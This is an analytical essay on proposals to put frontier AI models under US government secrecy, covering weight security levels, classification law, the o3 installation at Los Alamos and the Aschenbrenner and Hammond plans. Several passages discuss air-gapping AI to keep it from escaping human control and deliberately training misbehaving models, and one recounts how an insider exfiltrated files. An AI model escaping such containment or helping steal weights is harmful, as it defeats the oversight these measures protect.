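# Proposals to place frontier AI under government secrecy, 2023 to 2026

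## What it would mean to make frontier AI a state secret

Since 2023, commentators, consultants, former employees of AI companies and a commission of the US Congress have proposed that the United States guard its most advanced artificial intelligence (AI) much as it guards its nuclear weapon designs. The proposals concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A few private companies, nearly all of them American, build these models and sell access to them. So far, the companies have mostly decided what to publish and how well to protect the rest. Under the proposals, the government would make some of those decisions.

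Secrecy, nationalization and security help can each happen without the others, though people who discuss the idea often conflate them. Secrecy restricts who may see AI information. Nationalization transfers a company or its assets to the state. An agency providing security help can warn a company about spies or test its defences without taking its property or restricting what it publishes. Secret work can also be privately managed. Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico, which designed the first atomic bombs, holds some of the most closely guarded information in the country, and a private contractor, Triad National Security, runs it for the government. Conversely, a government could buy an AI company and continue publishing its research.

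### Weights and methods

A trained model is a file of billions of numbers, called the model weights. Anyone who copies them can run the model on suitable hardware without help from the company that made it. *The classified frontier* (2026), an edition of the newsletter Exponential View, describes the usual arrangement, in which the weights stay on racks of chips in a data centre and customers send text in and get text back. It also mentions that Ethan Mollick, a business professor, once printed the weights of GPT-1, an early and very small OpenAI model, as a book.

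The file is worth stealing because so much money has gone into it. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues for the RAND Corporation, a US policy research institute, argues that the numbers are the product of the developer's spending on data, algorithms and computing power, so a thief who gets them has the "crown jewels" of the developer's work. But a file can also be locked up. A company can keep few copies, encrypt them, limit the number of people who can access them, and watch for large transfers out of the building.

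Algorithmic secrets are harder to protect. They consist of unpublished knowledge about how to train or improve models, such as how to select data, which training recipes work and which promising ones failed. Some of this is recorded in code and documents, but much of it can be stated in a sentence, and researchers who resign still know it. California, where most of the leading American laboratories are based, does not enforce most non-compete agreements. Trade secret law forbids researchers to hand over a former employer's methods, but passing on an idea from memory is much harder to prove than copying a file.

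In October 2026, the FBI arrested an OpenAI engineer on a charge of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. The company found the thumb-sized device in a USB port behind the room's television (Reuters, *FBI arrests Saudi OpenAI engineer over covert recording device, DOJ says*, 2026). OpenAI said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or taken weights, source code or customer data (The Times of Israel, *FBI arrests Saudi OpenAI employee accused of bugging company conference room*, 2026). He is presumed innocent, and prosecutors have alleged neither a motive nor direction by a foreign government (Constantin, *The charged OpenAI engineer had a one-way ticket out of the US*, 2026). If the allegation is true, the device was meant to record conversations, which securing the weights would not have protected.

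A developer can also copy a model without taking either the file or the method, by training a weaker model on its outputs, a technique called distillation. *The classified frontier* recounts Anthropic's finding that three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, together generated more than 16 million conversations with its Claude models to use as training data. The newsletter concludes that containment is no longer feasible. That seems too strong, since distillation only approximates the original and a company can restrict who uses its models. But securing the weights protects less than one might expect if anyone with an account can still query the model.

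### The fear of foreign spies

Nearly all the proposals are motivated by the worry that a foreign intelligence service, usually China's, will steal what American companies have built. RAND's 2024 report introduced the standard terms for discussing this threat. Its researchers listed 38 distinct ways to attack a developer to get its model weights, and estimated how feasible each would be for different kinds of attacker. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, a co-author's security company, describes these attackers as ranging from opportunistic criminals to well-resourced states.

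The report then defined five security levels by the attackers each should be able to stop. Security Level 1 (SL1) should stop amateurs, SL2 professional criminals looking for easy targets, and SL3 cybercrime syndicates and disloyal insiders. SL4 should withstand the routine operations of leading state hacking services, and SL5 should withstand the same class of attacker when the theft is its top priority. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a first technical standard published in May 2026, describes such an attacker as having state infrastructure and expertise years ahead of anything publicly known.

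Reaching SL5 is not a matter of buying better software. Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* lists cyber, physical, insider and supply chain security among its components, which means that the guards, the staff and the makers of the chips all come into it. RAND urged developers to begin early on measures that take years to build: physical limits on how much data can leave the machines that hold the weights, hardware that answers queries but will not release the file, and completely isolated networks for training and research. Researchers who are used to moving code and data freely between machines would feel that last measure every day. (Leopold Aschenbrenner, formerly of OpenAI, published his own list of demanding security measures in the same year.)

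There is little public evidence of how far the companies have come since. In *Security*, an undated talk on the website of the research organization FAR.AI, the speaker guessed that most frontier laboratories were somewhere between finishing SL2 and reaching SL3, with a few perhaps starting on parts of SL4. The speaker stressed that nobody states this publicly, so it is only one informed person's estimate. The government has become more involved. In June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum directing agencies to guard frontier models and their data centres from foreign adversaries, according to *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

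The criminal cases give some support to the fear. A federal grand jury indicted Linwei Ding in March 2024 for stealing trade secrets from Google. A later, heavier indictment charged him with seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade secret theft, all related to AI technology, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California's *Superseding Indictment Charges Chinese National In Relation To Alleged Plan To Steal*. Ding had worked at Google, and the engineer in the recording case worked at OpenAI. Both prosecutions concern insiders, and in neither case did prosecutors accuse anyone of breaking in from abroad and stealing a frontier model. A successful break-in by a first-rate intelligence service might never reach a courtroom or even be discovered.

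### How the United States keeps information secret

American companies already protect their secrets by contract. The heaviest penalties they can impose are dismissal and a lawsuit. In the same week as the arrest, OpenAI said it had fired three researchers for breaking its rules on sensitive information, and the three replied in a public letter that the abrupt firings could undermine a culture in which staff raise safety concerns. State secrecy adds the threat of prison, and the government, rather than the company, decides what is secret. It takes several legal forms, which differ greatly in how far they apply to private research.

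**Classification by executive order** is the usual form of government secrecy. Under Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in 2009, an authorized official decides that disclosing certain information could damage national security and marks it Confidential, Secret or Top Secret, depending on how serious the damage would be. The information must then be kept in approved safes and on approved networks, and anyone who repeats it in a new document must carry the marking over. The official also sets a date or event at which the secrecy should end. The order covers only information that the government owns, produces, commissions or controls. This limit matters for AI because a training method that a company invents with its own money is not covered unless a contract or purchase brings it under government control. The order also exempts basic scientific research that has no clear relation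 to national security.

**Restricted Data** is secret from the moment it exists, without any official having to decide that it should be. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954, building on a law of 1946, applies this label to information about the design, manufacture and use of nuclear weapons, the production of plutonium and enriched uranium, and the use of those materials to generate energy. Such information is nicknamed "born secret". It is secret even if a private citizen worked it out at home, and it remains so until the government removes it from the category. In 2025 several authors proposed rules of this type for AI. Such rules are attractive because they cover private work that nobody in government has yet looked at.

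**Patent secrecy orders** also reach private inventors, but only those who apply for a patent. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the patent office shows sensitive applications to defence agencies. If an agency objects to publication, the office orders the inventor to keep the invention secret and withholds the patent. Each order lasts up to a year, and the office can renew it for as long as the agency asks. The inventor may claim compensation. The orders don't cover AI methods that a company keeps as trade secrets, or model weights, which are not normally patented.

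A **security clearance** is the government's permission to see classified information. The government grants it after investigating the applicant's finances, relatives, foreign contacts and past conduct, which can take months. With rare exceptions, only US citizens can get one, and that alone would be a serious problem for AI companies, because many of their researchers come from abroad. Clearance holders must also need the particular information for their job. For example, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2026) describes in its magazine a chatbot that its staff built to search more than two million documents on the laboratory's classified network. One obstacle was making sure that each user had both the clearance and the need to know for the files that came up.

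The most sensitive work takes place in a **SCIF**, or Sensitive Compartmented Information Facility, a room or building secured against eavesdropping. Visitors leave their phones outside, the walls deaden sound, and inspectors approve the room before anyone uses it. These rules are meant to prevent someone from hiding a device in the room, as a colleague could do behind the television in an ordinary conference room.

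### A scale for the proposals

The proposals differ considerably in how much the state would have to do. Each falls somewhere on a five-step scale, from the mildest to the most drastic.

1. **Security advice to companies.** Agencies share warnings, publish guidance and offer to test defences. A company may take the advice or ignore it.
2. **Clearances and classified briefings for staff.** The government vets some employees so that it can tell them what foreign services are up to. Here the secrets are the government's, and the company's own research stays as open or as closed as before.
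3. **Compulsory security rules.** A law, a regulator or a condition in a contract obliges companies to protect their models to a set standard, with inspections and penalties. The company still owns its secrets, and still decides which employees to trust with them within the rules.
4. **Classification of weights or research.** The government decides who may see the material, and disclosure can be a crime. Ordinary commercial sale of the model becomes difficult, and so does employing anyone who can't get a clearance.
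5. **A state-run project.** The government sets the goal, pays for the work and controls who does it and where. This is what people usually mean by a "Manhattan Project for AI", after the wartime programme that built the atomic bomb.

The largest jump on the scale is from compulsory rules to classification, because classification takes away the company's power to decide who learns what it knows. The scale does not measure ownership. A state-run project may rely on private contractors, as the original Manhattan Project did when the chemical firm DuPont built and ran its plutonium works at Hanford, and a nationalized company might operate under nothing stricter than compulsory security rules. RAND's levels are also separate from this scale, because they measure how strong the defences are. A company could in principle reach SL5 voluntarily, and a government could classify a model but still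 guard it badly.

### OpenAI's o3 at Los Alamos

A frontier model has already gone onto a secret government network. In January 2025 OpenAI agreed to put one of its reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos. OpenAI's *Strengthening America’s AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* (2025) describes a resource for scientists at Los Alamos and two other weapons laboratories, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia. For work on nuclear security, the company promised to review uses selectively and to have OpenAI researchers with security clearances advise on AI safety. At least some OpenAI staff were therefore already on the second step of the scale.

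Keating (2026) reports in the Vox news article *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer* that an OpenAI representative arrived in May 2025 with armed security and locked metal briefcases containing the weights of o3, then the company's leading reasoning model. OpenAI was selling access to o3 to the public at the time.

*The classified frontier* says the briefcases were needed because Venado's network was classified and had no connection to the outside, so nobody could download a model onto it. The dates make this less certain. Keating writes that scientists first used the system for a wide range of research and that the laboratory moved Venado to a secure network only in August. But Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Venado’s Yearlong Voyage Powers Vital AI Science* (2025), dated May 8, describes the move as already under way, and the laboratory's announcement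 of August 28 places it "earlier this year". That announcement, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025), confirms that o3 was running on the classified machine but does not mention how the weights got there. The published accounts do not settle whether the laboratory was preparing for the move when the briefcases came or OpenAI simply did not want to send its most valuable file over a network.

Neither OpenAI nor the laboratory described o3 itself as classified. The secrets were the laboratory's network, the questions that scientists put to the model, and the data they gave it for purposes such as studying how plutonium ages. Anyone with a subscription could use another copy of the same model at the time. On the scale above, the transfer therefore falls far short of classifying the weights. If the laboratory went on to train its copy with weapons data, the new weights might contain some of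 that information, and the government would have good reason to treat them as it treats the data.

But Keating reports that the move cut off a number of research projects that had been using Venado. This is a big reason the laboratory ordered two new supercomputers, one for weapons research and the other for less sensitive science. He also found people at Los Alamos who doubted that the secrecy of the 1940s could work for AI. Geoff Fairchild, a deputy director of the laboratory's National Security AI Office, pointed out that only a handful of people understood what was going on in the early days of nuclear energy, whereas much of AI now develops in the open. The government then could also tightly control uranium and plutonium, and the knowledge was of little use without them.

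## The first calls, and a reported White House threat, 2023 to 2024

The public argument over whether AI resembles the atomic bomb was about three years old when Geoff Fairchild questioned copying the secrecy of the 1940s. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and the much stronger GPT-4 in March 2023. Within weeks, people close to the industry began asking governments to take charge of the most dangerous research. They feared the AI itself much more than foreign spies, and wanted it isolated mainly to keep it from escaping.

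### Three essays of 2023

In April 2023, Ian Hogarth, an investor in AI start-ups and co-author of the annual State of AI Report, warned in a Financial Times essay of "God-like AI", which he thought could escape human control and understanding. According to Longreads' summary, *We Must Slow Down the Race to God-Like AI* (2023), he asked companies to cooperate, accept some government oversight and spend more on alignment research, which tries to make AI systems do what people intend.

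His more drastic idea was an "island", a single, highly secure facility where researchers would try to build God-like AI. The facility would be air-gapped, meaning it had no connection to outside networks, and governments would outlaw all other attempts to build such AI. A system could leave the island for commercial use only once its makers had proved it safe.

Hogarth's precedent for taking dangerous research away from profit-seeking companies was CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva that a group of states runs jointly. CERN is an odd model for a sealed facility, because its founding convention rules out military work and requires the laboratory to publish its results. We can infer from the comparison that governments would hold the research jointly, but not what they would keep secret. The systems would stay behind the air gap, and it is hard to see how the island could publish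 its methods, since anyone who read them could try to build the same thing illegally elsewhere. Hogarth's aim was safety, and an island shared between governments would be poorly suited to beating China. The British government appointed him in June 2023 to lead a new AI taskforce, which later became the AI Safety Institute. The institute tests companies' models and has never tried to confine their research.

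In May 2023, Samuel Hammond, an economist at a Washington think tank, called for a Manhattan Project for AI safety in a Politico essay. He set out the details a week later in the Foundation for American Innovation's *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety* (2023). Under his plan, the government would compel the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind to join a public-private venture. Officials from the Department of Energy, which oversees the nuclear weapons laboratories, or from another civilian agency would supervise it. The companies would disclose their plans in confidence, agree on safety rules and help the government build its own air-gapped data centres.

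The degree of secrecy would depend on the risk. Hammond borrowed the idea of graded tiers from biology laboratories and gave each tier a colour:

- **Green** covered work that used or extended existing models, which included nearly all commercial products. Companies could carry on as before.
- **Orange** covered models somewhat more powerful than GPT-4. Developers would have to tell the government their plans confidentially, submit to safety tests and outside audits, and keep the model weights unpublished.
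- **Red** covered the riskiest research, including the largest training runs. Companies could do this work only in secure government data centres, under official supervision and with clearance.

Some of the data centres would be "top secret" and reserved for Red work. Orange amounts to compulsory security rules, the third step on the scale, while Red comes close to a state-run project. But Hammond also wanted to open up some of what companies kept to themselves, by giving academics and other outside researchers facilities to study the insides of large models. Few of them could do this at the time.

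Hammond wanted the government to build models far larger than any company could profitably train, so that researchers would learn about dangerous abilities years before they reached the market. He did not want to slow AI down. He said that GPT-4 had cost at most $200 million to train and the original Manhattan Project $24 billion in today's money, and argued that several billion dollars would be enough. Researchers could then deliberately train models to misbehave, which he thought was too risky for a private company.

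Such a project might create the thing it was meant to guard against. Hammond accepted that risk because he preferred to find out under controlled conditions whether an AI's abilities could suddenly take off. He thought a frightening result would at least give the world solid grounds for stopping. His argument depends on the air gap holding against a system more capable than any that people have tried to contain, and he gave little reason to think it would.

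Hammond suggested assigning training runs to tiers by their computing power, but conceded that the threshold might have to fall whenever someone found a more efficient method. A company that privately discovered such a method could do Red research while appearing to do Orange. To prevent this, officials would need to know about algorithmic secrets as they arose, and Hammond's disclosure rules would have applied to every AI company under US jurisdiction. The arms race he wanted to prevent was between American companies, and his follow-up does not mention China.

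In Politico in August 2023, Charles Jennings, a former chief executive of an AI company, urged the United States "to nationalize key parts of AI" and proposed a "Humane AI Commission". The article *What AI nationalization could really look like* revisits his essay and treats it as part of the safety case for government involvement, which starts from the question of who decides when a system is powerful enough to need public oversight.

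Nationalization of this kind would make secrecy much easier, though it would not by itself make anything secret. If the state bought a company, existing classification rules would allow an official to immediately classify the training methods the company had invented with its own money.

The calls to nationalize soon met opposition. *History shows that nationalizing AI will likely suffocate US innovation*, an opinion piece in The Hill, criticized the suggestion that AI should follow the model of the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian body that took over the American bomb programme after the Second World War. The piece describes a system in which the federal government owns the infrastructure and private firms operate it, in a passage that OODA Loop, a technology and security news site, also carried. The writer thought this system had held nuclear technology back, and recommended market-driven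 experiments under light regulation.

The history partly supports this view. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, private companies could not own reactors until Congress relaxed the rule in 1954. But the Atomic Energy Commission also kept most reactor technology secret in those years, so we cannot tell from its record whether state ownership or secrecy did more of the damage. Someone who wanted the government to own AI data centres while leaving research open could fairly reply that nobody has tried that combination.

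### "Would you open source the Manhattan Project?"

By the spring of 2024, the comparison between AI and the atomic bomb had become an argument about China. A quarrel on X between the investors Vinod Khosla and Marc Andreessen did much to bring this about. Both had a financial interest in the dispute. Khosla's firm had put $50 million into OpenAI in 2019, while Andreessen funds start-ups through the venture capital firm he co-founded, Andreessen Horowitz, and has long defended open-source AI, which anyone may download and alter.

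Elon Musk had just sued OpenAI, alleging among other things that it had betrayed its founding agreement by no longer making its work open source. Khosla defended the company, and Andreessen accused him of "lobbying to ban open source". On 2 March Khosla asked, "Would you open source the Manhattan Project?" He added that AI was more serious for national security, because the United States was in a "tech economic war" with China that it had to win. Confino (2024) describes the exchange in *Elon Musk, Marc Andreessen, and other tech billionaires bicker*.

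Andreessen replied the next day by taking the comparison literally. If AI in 2024 is like atomic technology in 1943 and the danger is the Chinese Communist Party getting hold of it, he wrote, then OpenAI would need rigorous vetting and clearances, constant internal surveillance, and hardened buildings with armed guards day and night. He said it instead had "the security equivalent of swiss cheese", and that a spy could bribe the cleaners to plug USB devices into laptops. He assumed that China was already downloading all American AI research and code every night. Hetzner (2024), in *Marc Andreessen says OpenAI is the ‘security equivalent of swiss cheese’*, quotes his conclusion that "OpenAI must be immediately nationalized."

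Andreessen was not serious, and in a follow-up post he wrote that "every part of this is absurd". He argued that AI "isn't nukes, it's math", that companies of every size and open-source developers should be free to work on it, and that the state should not nationalize AI companies in law or in effect. Hetzner explains that Andreessen was ridiculing OpenAI's secretiveness and people like Khosla, whom he called "AI authoritarians".

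The argument is a reductio ad absurdum, which refutes a claim by drawing an unacceptable conclusion from it. If AI is like the bomb, then its developers need military security and a state takeover. Nobody wants that, so AI is not like the bomb. But an opponent can accept the conclusion, and someone already convinced that AI is like the bomb will read the same posts as recommendations.

Khosla agreed in part, saying that the government should provide the most advanced AI developers with "national cyber help and protection", and that it should be "required" of them. On the scale, he wanted security advice and compulsory security rules, but not classification or a takeover. Musk agreed that a state could easily steal OpenAI's intellectual property. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, saw the security argument as a threat to open research. Confino quotes him complaining that some people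 were lobbying governments to ban or limit open-source AI, some citing military and economic security and others "the fantasy of existential risk".

Three months later, Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay series Situational Awareness argued that AI companies need state-grade secrecy. It reprints the "swiss cheese" passage as evidence but leaves out the post in which Andreessen called the whole thing absurd. The omission is less unfair than it looks, because the reasons Andreessen gave in that post concern the comparison with nuclear weapons and the freedom to develop AI, and it is not clear that he was also withdrawing his low opinion of OpenAI's security. Reprinting the claim about nightly downloads does not add support for it, since Andreessen labelled it "my own assumption" and offered no evidence.

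### The reported threat

Andreessen says he soon heard government officials state the conclusion he had called absurd. TechCrunch's *Why Marc Andreessen was ‘very scared’ after meeting with the Biden administration* (2024) dates his meetings with them to May 2024, about two months after the quarrel on X. He found the meetings "absolutely horrifying" and said they were a large part of why he endorsed Donald Trump for president that summer.

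Andreessen told the story in December 2024 on *Honestly*, the podcast of the journalist Bari Weiss. By his account, the officials told him not to fund AI start-ups, because the government meant to leave the technology to a few large companies under its control. MRC Free Speech America (2026), a conservative advocacy group, quotes him from the interview as saying that start-ups were "not going to be allowed to exist". Andreessen said he objected that nobody could lock AI down, because people everywhere were already learning the mathematics. He said the officials answered that during the Cold War the government had "classified entire areas of physics" and that whole branches "basically went dark and didn't proceed". They told him they would "do the same thing to the math underneath AI" if they decided they needed to.

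Even on this account, the officials claimed a power and said they might use it, but did not announce a plan. By the time Andreessen told the story in public, he also had reasons to tell it in its most alarming form, though that doesn't show he made the exchange up. The Free Press's interview page, *Marc Andreessen on AI, Tech, Censorship, and Dining with Trump*, reports that he had given at least $4.5 million to political committees supporting Trump. It also discloses that he and his wife were small early investors in the publication, which Weiss founded.

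His business partner Ben Horowitz has partly supported his account. In February 2026, podcast host Alexander Wissner-Gross (AWG) asked him about the meeting in *A Conversation with Ben Horowitz*. Horowitz recalled telling the official that AI is fundamentally mathematics, so restricting models would mean outlawing some mathematics. He said he was astonished when the official replied, "Yes, we can do that," and added that the government had done it with nuclear physics in the 1940s and that some of that work was still classified.

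In both versions, an investor said that the government could not restrict mathematics, and an official replied that it could, citing physics as the precedent. Much of the rest differs. In Andreessen's account, he made the objection and several officials answered, while in Horowitz's, Horowitz made it and one official answered. The listing for Diamandis's podcast episode *Ben Horowitz* also refers to a single Biden administration official. According to Andreessen, the officials boasted that whole branches of physics went dark in the Cold War. The official in Horowitz's account made the narrower claim that the government had restricted nuclear physics in the 1940s, and in this version he said nothing about intending to do the same to AI.

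Horowitz's account is weak corroboration. He shares Andreessen's business interests, he was speaking 21 months after the meeting, and the question he was asked already contained the claim that officials had planned to classify AI as they had classified physics. But his account carries some weight because he did not simply repeat his partner's story. If Horowitz remembers the meeting more accurately, a remark about what the government is able to do may have become a threat in the retelling.

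There is much less evidence from the officials' side. Ben Buchanan, who had advised the Biden White House on AI, discussed its thinking at length with the journalist Ezra Klein in March 2025. The published summary of *The Government Knows AGI is Coming* (Klein, 2025) lists competition with China, security risks, jobs and the need for safety measures, but does not mention classifying research. This omission is not a denial that a particular remark was made in a meeting. A year later David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, recirculated Andreessen's clip and said that the officials responsible had since gone to work for Anthropic. This brought the story to a new audience, but MRC Free Speech America reports no new testimony about what anyone said in the meeting.

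An official therefore probably told the two investors that the government could restrict the mathematics of AI. Neither man names the official in his account, so it is unclear how senior he was or whether he spoke for anyone else. No named official has confirmed the exchange, and no known document shows that the administration considered classifying AI research. It is also unclear whether the others present would dispute the story.

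The administration's public actions are evidence against such a plan. In July 2024 a Commerce Department agency advised against restricting open-weight models for the time being, because it found too little evidence of harm. In October a presidential memorandum directed agencies to share security and counterintelligence information with AI developers, which is the first step on the scale. The administration's most restrictive measure, in January 2025, required licences to export the weights of the most advanced closed models. It exempted published weights, which an administration trying to hide the mathematics of AI probably would not have done. The Trump administration announced in May that it would scrap the rule.

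### Which physics was secret

The precedent the official reportedly cited is about half true. Physicists began the secrecy themselves. Situational Awareness recounts how Leo Szilard urged his colleagues in 1939 and 1940 to stop publishing on nuclear fission, for fear that Germany would build a bomb first, while Niels Bohr insisted that secrecy must never enter physics. Szilard largely prevailed. From 1940, American scientists ran a voluntary committee that held back sensitive papers, and journals printed some of them only after the war.

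In August 1945, days after the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, the US government published the Smyth Report, an official account of the general science behind the bomb. The 1946 law created the "born secret" category of Restricted Data, which covered a good deal of physics, including how metals behave under the pressure of an implosion and some measurements of how readily nuclei absorb neutrons. The government released much of the reactor science in the mid-1950s. Weapon design and much of the technology for enriching uranium are still secret.

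Most of physics stayed open. Physicists developed the modern theory of how light and matter interact in the late 1940s, at conferences and in ordinary journals. Particle physicists published their discoveries even when the Atomic Energy Commission had paid for the accelerators. Bell Laboratories announced the transistor to the press in 1948. Relativity and cosmology were never secret. Restricted Data is defined by its connection to nuclear weapons and materials, so it did not cover theorists' work on anything else. A retelling of the White House story on the Portal Wiki, a site devoted to a podcast by the mathematician Eric Weinstein, is therefore wrong that the government had restricted "theoretical physics".

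Controlled fusion, the attempt to generate power by joining light nuclei, is the best example of a whole branch of physics that "went dark", but it is wrong to say that it "didn't proceed". The United States classified its fusion programme in the early 1950s and opened it in 1958, after British and Soviet scientists had worked on the same problem in parallel. In those years, research continued in secret at Princeton, Los Alamos, Livermore and elsewhere. Weapons physics also went dark but continued, and the United States tested its first full-scale hydrogen device in 1952.

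Horowitz draws two further lessons from the period, and both are weak. He told Wissner-Gross that classification achieved nothing, because the Soviet Union got the bomb anyway, down to the trigger mechanism. Soviet spies did steal the design of the plutonium bomb, and the first Soviet test, in 1949, used a close copy. But this shows that the secrecy failed to keep out spies, and people who want tighter security at AI companies would make the same point. He also wondered whether fundamental physics has progressed so little since the days of Einstein and von Neumann because someone kept an important idea secret, though he admitted that he did not know what the government had classified. But if fundamental physics has slowed down, the slowdown has been in research that was never secret.

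Cryptography is a closer precedent for making mathematics secret. In the early 1970s mathematicians at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, worked out how two people can exchange secret messages without first sharing a key. Britain kept this secret until 1997, but the secrecy made little difference elsewhere because American academics discovered the same methods independently and published them in 1976 and 1977. A government can keep its own employees' mathematics secret, but it cannot stop other people from having the same idea.

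The US National Security Agency found it harder to restrict the work of mathematicians outside government. In 1978, on the agency's advice, the patent office issued a secrecy order on a cryptographic device invented by George Davida, a professor in Wisconsin. Academics protested, and the government withdrew the order within months. By the early 1980s the agency had settled for asking researchers to send it their papers voluntarily before publication.

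An administration that wanted to hide the mathematics of AI in 2024 would have faced the same problem on a larger scale. Universities teach the basic methods to undergraduates, and Google's researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017. The government could not have made any of that secret. It might have tried to classify the unpublished methods that companies were developing, but neither the ordinary classification rules nor Restricted Data covered private AI research. Congress would almost certainly have had to pass a new law.

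## Leopold Aschenbrenner's plan for a guarded government project, 2024

Leopold Aschenbrenner published Situational Awareness on 4 June 2024, a few weeks after the White House meetings that Andreessen describes. He had worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which studied how people could control AI much more capable than themselves. He predicts artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people at most intellectual work, by about 2027, and superintelligence, AI that far exceeds them, by 2030. Hogarth and Hammond had wanted to isolate advanced AI mainly to stop it from escaping. Aschenbrenner shares that worry, but his case for secrecy, in a chapter called "Lock Down the Labs", is mostly about China. In a later chapter he predicts that the government will end up in charge of developing advanced AI.

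### Weights later, methods now

Aschenbrenner began with the theft of a finished model's weights, which he compared to Nazi Germany receiving an exact duplicate of every atomic bomb made at Los Alamos. He thought such a theft mattered little in 2024, because GPT-4 would have done little for China without knowledge of how it was made. The theft he feared most would come just before an "intelligence explosion", when AI systems can do AI research themselves and each generation speeds up work on the next. A rival who stole an automated researcher at that point could run many copies of it and catch up from far behind. Companies would have to start preparing years earlier, because protecting the weights from a state means redesigning hardware and data centres. Google DeepMind, which he thought might have the best security of any laboratory, had published a scale of security levels from 0 to 4 and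 placed itself at 0.

He considered algorithmic secrets more urgent, and estimated that they could be worth 10 to 100 times more computing power. He assumed that better methods raise the efficiency of computing power by about half an order of magnitude a year, a factor of roughly 3.2. That rate is plausible. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND report by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), cites evidence that the computing power needed for a given performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, which is a factor of 2.8 a year. At Aschenbrenner's rate, a country that keeps two years of improvements secret can do with one chip what its rival needs ten to do, and after four years the ratio is a hundred to one. His estimate therefore depends on a lead in methods of two to four years.

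Aschenbrenner guessed that American export controls on chips had raised Chinese companies' computing costs about threefold. By his figures, one year of leaked methods would cancel out that increase.

Methods also need protection earlier than weights, because researchers invent them years before training the models that use them. Aschenbrenner thought that laboratories were already inventing the methods for AGI in 2024. The laboratories were running short of internet text to train on, and he expected the next advances to come from techniques such as reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and reward. If security did not improve within 12 to 24 months, he wrote, the key breakthroughs would leak to China and the damage would be irreversible.

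Aschenbrenner's evidence that security was bad is mostly anecdotal. He describes thousands of people with access to important secrets, hardly any background checks, gossip at San Francisco parties and screens that anyone can read through office windows. Friends told him that ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, had emailed nearly everyone named on Google's Gemini paper to recruit them. His best-documented case is Linwei Ding's. According to the indictment he quotes, Ding pasted Google's files into Apple Notes on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them to his own account, which helped him avoid immediate detection.

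### Why he wanted the state to guard them

Aschenbrenner thought companies could handle ordinary industrial espionage on their own. He pointed as a model to trading firms such as Jane Street, whose staff could give away the firm's advantage in an hour's conversation but mostly don't. He also estimated that only dozens of people at a laboratory need the details of any one breakthrough, few enough to vet and watch closely.

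The comparison with trading firms overstates AI companies' chances of keeping secrets. Trading firms commonly pay departing staff to stay away from competitors for months, which California law makes difficult for AI companies. Trading firms also don't sell a product that outsiders can query for clues about how it works.

Against a state that made theft its top priority, he thought private effort would fail. He cites an unnamed security expert's estimate that China could probably still steal AGI's weights after a private crash programme, and that only something like a government project could reduce the chance to single digits. In his view only the government can subject employees to intense vetting, threaten them with prison for leaks and defend data centres with military-grade security, and only its agencies have long experience of fighting state spies. He expected the full programme to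 include:

- data centres with no connection to outside networks, under guard like the most secure military bases, both for training models and for running them afterwards;
- new hardware encryption, and extreme scrutiny of every supplier of equipment;
- SCIFs for all research staff;
- security clearances, regular integrity tests, constant monitoring, strict separation between teams and less freedom to leave;
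- sign-off by several people before anyone runs code;
- continual attempts by the National Security Agency (NSA), or a similar body, to break in.

Some of Aschenbrenner's own examples of successful espionage count against the government, including the theft of 22 million security clearance files from the US government and the infiltration of an air-gapped atomic weapons programme. He concedes that the government's record is imperfect but replies that nobody else has its powers. That is a fair reply to anyone who thinks companies would do better at security, but it doesn't show that the government would do well enough.

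AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) finds the staff harder to secure than the buildings. By one measure, nearly half of top-tier AI researchers are originally from China, and the government might be unable to complete background checks on many of them. Dean Ball, then a research fellow at George Mason University's Mercatus Center, predicted that engineers ordered to live in rural North Dakota would join a start-up instead. People with clearance can also leak secrets, as the NSA contractor Edward Snowden did in 2013. Anne Neuberger, who became the NSA's chief risk officer after that leak, described how the agency came to treat every insider as a possible threat and to require two people's approval for high-risk tasks.

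Sella Nevo, lead author of RAND's 2024 report on securing weights, told AI Frontiers that the strictest level of protection would not put a whole company in a SCIF. Most employees don't need to read the full weights of the frontier model, so the harshest rules would apply only to small groups. Nevo was talking about weights, while Aschenbrenner also wanted to protect what researchers know, so Nevo's reassurance does not settle how to guard both. Brass-Gershovich, Nevo and colleagues later concluded in RAND's report on methods that protecting methods requires broader restrictions on daily work than protecting a file.

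### The project he expected

The *IV. The Project* section of *Situational Awareness* describes how the government would take charge. Aschenbrenner compared the process to the spring of 2020, when American officials dismissed the threat of Covid-19 and then, within weeks, shut down the country and spent trillions of dollars. He expected a similar turn once AI began to automate office work and produced a frightening demonstration, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon. The discovery of Chinese spies inside the laboratories might also prompt it. He expected the mood in Washington to turn grim around 2026 or 2027, and the project to be under way between late 2026 and 2028.

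Aschenbrenner suggested that AI laboratories, cloud computing firms and the government might form a joint venture through defence contracts, much like the Department of Defense's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin. He did not expect the government to seize the companies. They would "voluntarily" agree to merge their efforts (the quotation marks are his), much as they had made safety commitments to the White House in 2023. A few hundred researchers would move to a secure location, and Congress would pay for an enormous computing cluster. In a footnote, he called this arrangement unusually private for a weapon of mass destruction, since no company may possess an assembled nuclear weapon.

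Although Aschenbrenner leaves the details "for another day", defence contracts would also allow officials to classify the companies' new research under the ordinary rules, without waiting for Congress to pass a "born secret" law for AI. The project would therefore combine classification with state direction, the two most drastic steps on the scale, while leaving ownership largely private.

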